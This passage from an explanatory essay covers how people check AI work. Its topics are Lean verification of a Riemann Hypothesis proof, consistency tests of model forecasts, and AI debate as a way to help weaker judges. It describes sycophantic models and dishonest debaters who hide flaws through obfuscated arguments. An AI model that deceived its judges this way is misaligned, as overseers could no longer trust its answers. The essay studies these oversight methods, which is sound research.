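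What people had to read was much shorter. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a year earlier. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes it in full. In ordinary notation, it runs:

For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

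Natural numbers start at 0 in Lean, so the second condition excludes exactly −2, −4, −6 and so on. Without that condition, the statement would be false. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, while Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. A number theorist can check these details in a few minutes, but she also has to check or trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

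On 13 November, Buzzard published four questions to ask about such a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four on 21 November and certified that the proof is correct.

| Question | How people answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what it should? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's version |
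| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem in the code with Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes that contains no program to run, so hidden code in the original could not interfere with them. Sutherland records that nanoda took 28 minutes on a large computer and con-leche just over 3. The version of con-leche that came with Lean had given no verdict because it could not handle one kind of definition in the proof, but a newer version accepted the proof. The theorem depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports the same results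 from a separate check on another university's computers.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic published a shorter version of the proof, about 76,000 lines long, made with colleagues and Claude. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that it keeps the original's five main theorems and has also passed independent checks. At 1,000 lines a day, someone could read it in 76 days. The shorter version also makes an undiscovered bug an even less likely explanation, because the same bug would have had to survive the removal of more than 99% of the code.

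The certificate's validity doesn't depend on whether Alpöge or Claude is a reliable mathematician, so nobody had to judge that. A valid certificate doesn't mean that anyone understands the proof.

### What a person still has to read

A proof checker establishes that a theorem follows from the axioms, but someone has to check that it is the intended theorem. Buzzard gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of 3 or more. He writes this in Lean as a statement about all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. That statement is false, because natural numbers in Lean include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A machine could disprove it in one line, Lean would accept the proof, and a careless reader might think that Fermat's Last Theorem itself had been disproved.

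Mistakes like this can also make a statement too weak. Suppose a bank wants proof that no withdrawal can leave an account below zero. A programmer writes the balance and the withdrawal as natural numbers and asks for a proof that

balance − withdrawal ≥ 0.

A programmer might use natural numbers in Lean to state that a customer's bank balance never falls below zero after a withdrawal. Lean accepts a proof immediately, because natural numbers can't be negative and Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for them. The statement would be true even if the bank let customers withdraw money they did not have. Checking the proof doesn't reveal this problem, because the proof has no mistakes.

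These statements are short enough for a reader to spot the problem, but others depend on long chains of definitions. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to the Xena post, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means. An AI system wrote them, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

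He thinks the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. He is partly right, because if a faulty definition had left one of the groups off the list, the classification would be false and no valid proof would exist. But a definition that was too broad could let in extra groups, and the theorem would then be true but weaker than intended. So a proof rules out many mistakes in the definitions, but not the kind that affected the bank.

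Sometimes the formally proved theorem is not the paper's main one. Buzzard counts 290 of OpenAI's October theorems that came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with a Lean proof could easily assume that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

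Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports a different mismatch in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the Lean proof with the paper and found that the two do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, so the theorem has been formally verified even though the paper's argument has not.

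Experts can also disagree about whether a theorem answers the question people cared about. OpenAI announced in October that it had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which is part of one of the Millennium Prize problems. After the Lean code came out, Peter Woit argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official problem description explicitly excludes unless the proof also establishes further properties. His objection is to the theorem's statement, so checking the proof with more independent kernels couldn't settle it. That would take someone who knows the physics and has read the prize rules.

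Root.cz reports that on 29 November Axiom Math announced an extension of Alpöge's method to a wider family of zeta functions. An independent check the next day confirmed that the code compiles and relies on exactly three additional axioms, which stand in for published theorems. Someone still has to compare each axiom with the theorem it replaces. If an axiom is even slightly stronger than the published result, the new theorem may not follow from what mathematicians have proved. Making this comparison is much less work than refereeing the whole proof, but it requires a specialist.

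### Proofs that nobody can survey

Philosophers were arguing about unreadably long proofs well before AI could write them. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and used a computer to check them.

Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that accepting Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. He thought a proof should be convincing, formalizable, and surveyable, meaning that mathematicians can go through it and check it. Nobody could survey the computer's part of the argument. In his view, Appel and Haken had filled a gap in the proof with a well-designed experiment, so people believed the theorem partly on empirical grounds. He asked whether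 anyone should believe a supercomputer's report that ordinary arithmetic is inconsistent if the proof were too long for any mathematician to understand.

The philosopher Paul Teller replied that surveyability is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. A proof shouldn't be rejected because a student has trouble following it, or because a professional does. Others pointed out that mathematicians have always divided proofs into cases, and that Appel and Haken just had a great many. A large group of readers could also divide the work, although each would have to trust the others.

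Formal checking gave a more practical reply, because people could examine the program that checks a long proof instead of the proof itself. *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* notes that the four-colour theorem was formally verified in 2005, 29 years after the original proof. Tymoczko's supercomputer output only its result, whereas Alpöge released the whole proof, so anyone with a large enough computer can run a checker of their choice on it.

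Tymoczko was right that an empirical element remains. Confidence in the Riemann hypothesis now depends partly on the belief that certain programs and computers worked as intended. But confidence in an ordinary proof also depends on an empirical belief, that the referees were careful, and the history of the Kepler conjecture suggests that this belief can be less secure than the belief that the programs and computers worked.

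Johannes Kepler proposed in 1611 that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined some 250 pages of argument with extensive computer calculation. A leading journal appointed twelve referees. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all of the calculations, and the journal published it despite this.

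Hales was not satisfied with this, so he started a project to produce a formal proof, which he and his collaborators completed in 2014. Hales estimates that its roughly 500,000 lines took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's system took 11 days to write 13 million lines proving Fermat's Last Theorem. The human work that formal proof required was once the main practical argument for relying on referees, and much of that work is no longer needed.

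### Questions without a certificate

Most of what people ask of a knowledge technology has no formal statement. Suppose a town asks an AI model whether to build a flood wall that costs £6 million and will last for 50 years. A flood would cause £10 million of damage, and the model puts the chance of one at 1 in 50 each year. The expected saving is then 50 × 1/50 × £10 million = £10 million, so the model recommends building the wall. Lean could verify that this conclusion follows from the figures. But if the true chance is 1 in 100, the expected saving is only £5 million, which is less than the wall costs, even though every step of the proof is valid.

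No kernel can check how often the river floods, so the town needs measurements. It also has to decide what to count. The calculation leaves out the river view that residents would lose and the people a flood might kill. Someone could add terms for these, but choosing the terms and giving them values is most of the difficulty. A mathematician stating the Riemann hypothesis can start from a definition that experts have already agreed on, but there is no library of agreed definitions for flood walls, medical advice or foreign policy.

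People may still be able to check parts of an answer when they cannot check all of it. The judges in the Bendectin cases could follow the arithmetic that turned a doubled risk into an even chance that the drug had caused the injury, although they could not assess the studies behind the risk. People who questioned a model about stories they had not read could ask for a quotation and search for it in the text. If they found it, they knew the quotation was real, but they still had to decide whether it answered the question.

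## Testing whether a system's answers agree with one another

The town that asked about a flood wall could not check the model's estimate that the chance of a flood is 1 in 50 each year. But it could ask the model for the chance of at least one flood in the next 50 years. If each year's risk is independent of the others, a yearly chance of 1 in 50 makes this 1 − (49/50)⁵⁰, or about 64%. Suppose the model gives 39%, which would fit a yearly chance of 1 in 100. The town then knows, without measuring the river, that at least one of the two answers is wrong, and it has a reason to doubt the advice to build the wall.

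This is a consistency test. It needs no answer key, because the answers to related questions constrain each other.

### Testing a program that calculates sines

The tester who swapped two decimals to check their product was using metamorphic testing, a general method that T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu described in 1998.

Suppose a tester has a program that calculates sines and no other way to find them. She does know that sin(π − x) = sin x for every x. She can test the program as follows:

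1. She chooses an input, say x = 1.234, and runs the program on it.
2. She works out a related input, π − 1.234, which is about 1.9076.
3. She runs the program on that input too.
4. She compares the two outputs. If they differ by more than rounding can explain, the program is wrong.

A sine program that mistakenly treats its inputs as degrees would return 0.0215 and then 0.0333 for two angles, given in radians, that have the same sine. Because the answers differ, the tester can reject the program without knowing that both should have been about 0.9438.

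Engineers use the term "metamorphic relation" for a rule that connects a system's outputs. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example for language: replacing a word in a text with a synonym should not change how a model classifies the text's sentiment.

A program that always returns 0 passes the sine test for every x. The tester can catch it by adding another relation, but other wrong programs may still pass.

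| Program | sin(π − x) = sin x | sin²x + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1 | sin(−x) = −sin x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | pass | pass | pass |
| Always returns 0 | pass | fail | pass |
| Always returns 1/√2 | pass | pass | fail |
| Returns −sin x | pass | pass | pass |

The program in the last row gives every sine the wrong sign, yet its answers all agree with one another. Checking one answer against a known value, such as sin(π/2) = 1, would reveal the error, but the tester has to get that value from somewhere other than the program.

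### Chess positions, forecasts and bail

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied the method to AI systems whose individual answers people cannot check. One was Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human and rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). An amateur cannot tell whether a rating is right, but she knows that it should not change when the board is rotated, if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. She also knows that it should not change after the only legal move, and should hardly change after the move the program recommends.

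Leela usually passed. In 200,000 positions without pawns, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases, but by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%. Some of the rare failures were severe. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but put the chance at 0% once Black had made that move. An algorithm that repeatedly altered positions to make the ratings disagree found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did.

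Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for forecasts. They scored each conflict from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong violations.

| What the forecasts should satisfy | Strong violations by GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and will not happen add up to 100% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 12.5% |
| Running totals, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, never fall over time | 16.0% |
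| The chance of A times the chance of B given A equals the chance of B times the chance of A given B | 58.8% |

Researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made each suspect's criminal record better or worse and asked again. In 78 cases (5%), the model first refused bail, then granted it when the record was worse. Few lawyers would defend both decisions, even though they may disagree about who deserves bail.

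These models are now old, and more thinking time can remove some inconsistencies. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes how Martin and colleagues tested Stockfish, another chess program. For each position they tested, Stockfish gave equivalent boards the same rating once it searched deeply enough. Hu's team gave similar tests to six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models did much worse. In the best result, only 10.6% of rotated pairs received ratings within three pawns of each other, and the models often labeled legal rotated positions illegal.

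### A bet that always loses

Suppose a system gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning an election and a 50% chance of not winning. Someone who believes both figures should consider $0.60 a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the candidate wins, and $0.50 a fair price for one that pays $1 otherwise. If she buys both for $1.10, she loses $0.10 whatever the result, because exactly one ticket will pay out.

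The true chances must add up to 100%, so at least one of the forecasts is wrong, but the loss does not show which. If the candidate's true chance of winning is 60%, only the forecast for not winning is wrong. If it is 50%, only the forecast for winning is wrong, and if it is 90%, both are wrong.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes testing AI models with a theorem that Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s. It states that a set of probabilities allows no Dutch book exactly when 100% can be divided among the possible outcomes in a way that produces every probability in the set. A computer can search for the most profitable Dutch book against a system's answers. If it finds none, no other consistency test of those answers can find a conflict.

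Answers can pass this test and still be badly wrong, because the test accepts any way of dividing the 100% among the possible outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. Nobody could make a Dutch book against this forecaster, but the forecasts would be useless.

A tester might try to repair the election forecasts by changing them to 55% and 45%. One way to measure the error of a forecast is to square its distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The total error of the two forecasts is then:

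| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate wins | 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.410 | 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 |
| The candidate does not win | 0.6² + 0.5² = 0.610 | 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605 |

The repair reduces the total error either way, but only by 0.005. If the original 60% was right, the tester has also replaced a correct forecast with a wrong one.

### Results for newer models

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) scored ten kinds of check by how much a forecaster would be guaranteed to lose by betting on its own forecasts. They counted a pair of forecasts as a failure if the conflict was at least as bad as giving an event a 60% chance and its negation a 50% chance. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of negation checks on questions from forecasting sites.

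Paleka and colleagues also asked whether consistent forecasters were more accurate. On the same questions, violations of a check on conditional probabilities correlated at 0.92 with forecasting error. For violations of the negation check, the correlation was 0.60 on those questions but −0.36 on questions drawn from news articles, so passing that check is weak evidence of accuracy in general. They note that part of the overall relationship may arise because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

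Later models often pass the easiest checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models tested had excellent scores on two simple measures of consistency. Harder tests still reveal conflicts between models' answers.

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked, in separate sessions, for the probability that the next day's return would fall in each of 14 overlapping ranges. In one especially inconsistent set of answers, a model gave a 40% probability to a small fall and 38.33% to a small rise, which add up to 78.33%, but gave 81.67% to the range that covered both.

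The average guaranteed profit from betting against a model ranged from 0.002 per unit staked, for GPT-OSS-120B, to 0.20, for Mistral Small 3.2. The more consistent models also tended to forecast more accurately, although the models differed much less in accuracy. Irrelevant remarks could make the answers less consistent, as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" did for GPT-OSS-120B.

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B at once, the conflicts almost disappeared. A model that sees all the questions can work out some answers from the others, so a tester who wants to find conflicts should ask them separately. The test also worked on forecasts of returns on a day ten years away, which nobody can score yet.

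Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether a model's overall estimate agreed with its estimates for the separate cases. One question concerned 300 batteries from two production lines. DeepSeek V4-Pro said that a battery chosen at random would have a 67% chance of keeping most of its capacity if someone charged it slowly. In separate sessions, it said that 54% of the batteries came from the older line, where 79% of slowly charged batteries kept their capacity. The other 46% came from the newer line, where 39% did. These answers imply a chance of

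0.54 × 0.79 + 0.46 × 0.39 ≈ 0.61, or 61%.

The 67% was wrong. It was the proportion among batteries that technicians had actually charged slowly, and most of those came from the older line, where slowly charged batteries did better. The model's answers about the separate lines were right.

Mistakes like this were rare when the question supplied all the numbers. They were more common when a model had to infer something, such as whether a news source was careful, from a record of the source's past reports. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct estimate differed by less than 2 percentage points on average from the one implied by the separate answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 were significantly less consistent.

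A large conflict was a useful warning of error. Within each model, direct estimates that conflicted strongly with the separate answers had 2.2 to 4.8 times the error of those that agreed closely. This is partly inevitable, since two estimates that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. But the tester could not use the same rule for every model to choose between the two estimates. When they conflicted strongly, the estimate implied by the separate answers was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini, but only 28% of the time for Haiku.

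### Errors that repeat

The simplest consistency test is to ask the same question several times. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked language models trivia and science questions 16 times each. They separated errors that varied between attempts from errors that a model repeated every time. Larger models made far fewer of the varying errors but about as many repeated errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Repeated errors therefore made up a larger share of their mistakes.

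A detector that looked for disagreement between a model's answers to the same question worked well on errors that varied between attempts, but did only about as well as chance on errors the model repeated. Asking a different model may help. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. These models are much weaker than current ones, so the proportions may have changed, but a detector of this kind will miss a repeated error in any model.

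Burns and colleagues also tried to use consistency to find out what a model knows, by searching its internal activity for a feature that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, as truth does. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that arbitrary features can meet the method's consistency conditions too, just as the program that returns −sin x satisfies every relation without being correct. In their experiments, such methods sometimes found a different prominent feature instead of knowledge.

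### Training a system to be consistent

If consistency tests find errors, developers could train models to pass the tests, and Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that they should. For example, developers could penalise a sycophantic model for changing its answer to suit the user, even without knowing the right answer.

A model might learn to pass consistency checks by being so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and rewording checks. It fails a check on conditional probabilities, because if A has a 50% chance and B has a 50% chance given A, the chance of both is 25%, not 50%. To discourage such caution, Pres and colleagues recommend combining consistency training with training that rewards helpful and specific answers. Always agreeing with the user is also a form of consistency, and they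 cite an experiment by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made sycophancy worse.

Improving one kind of consistency may not improve the others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer each question together with its opposite, strong violations of the negation check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong violations of the rewording check rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to satisfy a chosen check. It became more consistent on that check, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved.

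The clearest comparison comes from Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, who tried several ways to reconcile conflicting forecasts by GPT-5.1:

| Method | Change in violations | Change in forecasting error |
|---|---|---|
| Move the forecasts to the nearest consistent set | −100% | −2.8% |
| Use a language model with no special training | −100% | +4.0% |
| Train a model on outcomes and consistency, and show it the reasoning behind the forecasts | −82% to −90% | −9.3% |

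The first method resembles the repair of the election forecasts and also brought a small gain. The trained model left some conflicts unresolved but improved accuracy much more. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning from it, the gain shrank to 2.7%. Learning from outcomes can also improve consistency by itself. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues in which training on the results of forecasts reduced consistency violations, even though the training did not target them.

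Training a system to pass consistency tests will tend to make its answers coherent, but will do little to make them accurate unless another part of the training depends on the truth. It would also make the tests less informative. Consistency may correlate with accuracy in models that learned both from the same data, but that correlation could disappear once developers reward consistency directly. Testers would then do better to use consistency relations that the developers had not used in training.

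### Choosing the relations

Someone has to think of those relations. *LLMORPH* (2026) collects 191 of them and presents a tool for testing language models that has 36 built in. A longer list catches more errors but still misses any error that violates none of its relations. De Finetti's theorem does not remove this limit, because it covers only the events that the tester asks about.

The tester also has to be right about the relation, because a conflict proves that the system has made an error only if the relation really holds. The tester who knew only school algebra believes that adding up an infinite grid by rows gives the same total as adding it up by columns. Suppose she asks a system for both totals of the grid in Proof 4, and it correctly answers 0 by rows and 1 by columns. She will wrongly report an inconsistency.

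Hu and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem. In 223 of their 500 rotated chess pairs, the original position still had castling rights, which the rotated one could not have, so the two were not strictly equivalent. They kept only pairs whose two positions Stockfish rated almost equally. This was reasonable, but it relied on a stronger chess player to confirm that the positions were nearly equivalent.

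An AI model can suggest relations that the tester would not have thought of. Yuan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write the related questions for their forecasts. A proof checker can confirm a suggested relation if it is mathematical, but it can't determine whether two differently worded legal cases deserve the same verdict. The tester or a lawyer has to decide that before the test can begin.

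## Using AI critics and debates to help a weaker judge

A consistency test can show that a system has made a mistake somewhere, but the tester has to think of the related questions herself, and she can't tell from a conflict which answer is wrong. AI models can help her break a hard question into easier ones. They can also critique an answer or argue against each other in a debate. She still makes the final judgment, although in many experiments a weaker AI model takes her place.

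### One faulty program, three procedures

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a programming task small enough to show how each procedure works. The task uses trees, which are diagrams of connected points called nodes. One node is the root, and every other node hangs from exactly one node above it. A node's subtree is that node and everything below it. Given two numbers, n and s, the program has to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, if such a tree exists.

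A tree with three nodes can have only two shapes. If two nodes are attached directly to the root, the subtree sizes are 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5. If the nodes form a chain, the sizes are 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 6. An AI model wrote a program that rejected a total as too small only if it was less than n, the number of nodes, so with three nodes and a total of 3, the program would try to build a tree that cannot exist.

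Suppose a judge who couldn't write such a program has to decide whether this one is correct. She could start by breaking the question into parts:

1. Does the program reject every total that is too small?
2. Does it reject every total that is too large?
3. Does it build a correct tree for every other total?

The first part depends on the smallest possible total. Each node belongs to its own subtree, which adds n to the total. Each node except the root also belongs to the root's subtree, which adds at least another n − 1. The total is therefore at least 2n − 1, or 5 for three nodes, so the program's limit of n is too low.

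*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) calls this approach "factored cognition". A person splits a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable amount of time, and models can take over the subtasks. Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) how developers might extend the idea. They would train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks, let the person pass subtasks to it, then train a second model to imitate the person and the first model working together, and so on. The weakness of decomposition is that somebody has to ask the right questions. A judge who assumed that n was the correct limit would never ask for the smallest total.

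A second model can look for faults and write a critique, so that the judge only has to check the critique. In Elasky's experiment, the judge was an AI model weaker than the one that wrote the program. Without a critique, the judge worked through the sample cases and one trivial extra case, found no problem, and accepted the program. When it saw a critique that gave the limit of 2n − 1 and a failing example, it worked out the limit for itself, tried three nodes with a total of 3, and rejected the program.

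In a debate, the model that wrote the program can reply. It might defend its limit by arguing that each node counts once, so three nodes can give a total of 3. The critic would answer that the two lower nodes also count towards the root's subtree. They now disagree only about whether the root's subtree contains one node or three. The judge can settle that by drawing three dots, even if she doesn't understand the rest of the program.

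### What perfect debaters could achieve

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly. Two models state their answers and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which model gave the most true and useful information. One model's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

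One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose a model, the proposer, claims that there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are actually 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). A second model, the critic, disputes this:

1. The proposer claims 4 primes from 1 to 8 and 3 from 9 to 16. The critic disputes the range from 9 to 16.
2. The proposer claims 2 primes from 9 to 12 and 1 from 13 to 16. The critic disputes the range from 9 to 12.
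3. The proposer claims 1 prime from 9 to 10 and 1 from 11 to 12. The critic disputes the range from 9 to 10.
4. The proposer claims that 9 is prime and 10 is not. The judge sees that 9 = 3 × 3 and rules for the critic.

The judge only has to add pairs of numbers and, at the end, check whether a single number is prime. Each round halves the range, so a debate about how many primes there are up to a million would take about 20 rounds. If the proposer had given the true count, it could have answered every challenge truthfully and won.

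Irving and colleagues generalise this with a judge H that works in polynomial time, meaning that its working time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For a question q, the possibilities build up as follows:

- H(q) is true. The judge answers the question alone.
- There is an x for which H(q, x) is true. A model supplies something for the judge to check, such as a certificate.
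- There is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) is true. The proposer makes a claim x that survives every possible reply y.

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the question being debated. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, then with optimal play the judge can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of questions solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Shamir's theorem on interactive proofs covers the same class.

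Debate needs two provers, while interactive proofs need only one. But *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains that the single-prover results no longer hold if some steps depend on human judgement that nobody can write down as a formula. Competition between two provers can make efficient checking possible again.

The 2018 theorem depends on several assumptions. It assumes optimal play, so the critic always knows which half of the range is wrong, however much computing that takes. It also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake about the final small question, although Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. The two models must oppose each other, because if they cooperated, both could leave a mistake unmentioned. Finally, the judge must be able to follow how the parts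 combine, as with counts of primes, which simply add up. The considerations for and against a policy usually don't combine so simply. Irving and colleagues describe the theorem as an analogy and leave it to experiments to show whether debate works with people.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture, and each named a digit, one honestly and one falsely. They took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. The classifier identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, but it picked the honest side 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels. Lying was harder than it is in words because the dishonest program could only reveal pixels that were really in the picture, even if they were misleading.

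### Flaws that neither side can find

In the debate about primes, the critic could always say which half of the range was wrong. But *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports debates between people, with human judges, in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

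Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime without revealing its factors, which are extremely hard to find. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without finding a factor. Whichever claim the honest debater challenges, the dishonest one can split it into smaller ranges, and the debate will almost certainly end at a number that isn't a factor.

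Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to work, because the honest debater could explain why factors are hard to find. But they could construct similar arguments for every physics question they were studying. In these arguments, the dishonest debater keeps adding claims that would support the wrong answer, each with about a 50% chance of being true. After enough claims, some are false, but the dishonest debater doesn't know which.

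A judge can't guard against obfuscated arguments by distrusting long ones, since honest arguments may also be long. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and fails if any of them is wrong. If exactly one step is wrong, a judge who checks 10 at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Even if she is 99.9% sure of each step, and the chances of error are independent, she should be only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, sure that the argument holds. An honest argument and an obfuscated one can therefore look the same to her.

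Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) avoid the problem by making the proposer write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The critic can point to a faulty step, and the judge checks only that one. They prove that an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the argument is. To train a model to write legal contracts, for example, a person would have to read only a few sentences of each contract. They also verified one of their main theorems in Lean.

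This works only if the proposer can write out the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation may be short in a form an AI can judge, yet far too long for the AI to write out in steps a person can judge. An expert explaining a conclusion to a layperson has a similar difficulty, because the expert's concepts may summarize years of experience.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to keep debates short by changing the critic's job. A model called the prover splits its claim into subclaims, and another model, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The two models repeat the process on that subclaim, and a person judges the last subclaim they reach. The prover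 earns a reward in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it was right about the direction.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model can identify it. The estimator can predict that exactly one is false, with a 10% chance for each. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, so the estimator's 90% probability that it was true was only 10 percentage points too low. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, the error falls to about 1 point. The prover gains very little from obfuscation, and the estimator doesn't need to find the flaw.

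An estimator could use the same tactic against a correct argument by claiming that it must contain a mistake somewhere. The theorem's guarantee that an honest prover can win therefore covers only stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong.

For example, suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. If a random 10 of those 40 are wrong, the majority disappears. Each positive study then has a 25% chance of being wrong, while the conclusion has a 100% chance, so ρ is 4. In an argument that needs all of its 1,000 steps, a 0.1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong, so ρ is 1,000.

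The method rejects a correct argument if the prover can't find a stable version of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety, but it makes the method less useful for long chains of reasoning. The estimator also has to account for every combination of true and false subclaims, so the prover can't use many at once. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the original main theorem caused by the paper's definition of stability. The new theorem still concerns idealised debaters, and experiments would have to show whether real models behave like them.

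### Experiments with human judges

Early results with people were mixed. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues let human debaters argue at greater length about stories from the QuALITY dataset. The judges could not read the stories, but the debaters could show them quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single consultant whom the researchers told to defend the wrong answer half the time.

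Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI models as the debaters and again hid the story from the judges. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly with a debate and 60% without help. AI judges improved from 48% to 76%.

Hiding the story from the judge gives debate an advantage. If the question is where a character left a key, and the story says she put it under the doorstep, the honest debater can quote that sentence and the dishonest one has no sentence to quote in reply. The judge lacks only information, which she could have found herself with the story and enough time. A judge with less ability than the debaters faces a different problem. The tester who knew only school algebra could see every line of Proof 4, so a debater who quoted the faulty line would not have helped her unless it also explained why the line was wrong.

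*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's advantage in its experiments weakens when the judge can see the text. Debate also looks better when compared with an assigned consultant than with open consultancy, which is a harder baseline to beat.

Critiques may also help people without a debate. Elasky and colleagues cite work by Saunders and colleagues and by McAleese and colleagues in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes reported problems that did not exist. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but produced answers that were harder to criticise, so a stronger critic may only keep pace with a stronger system.

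### Experiments with AI judges

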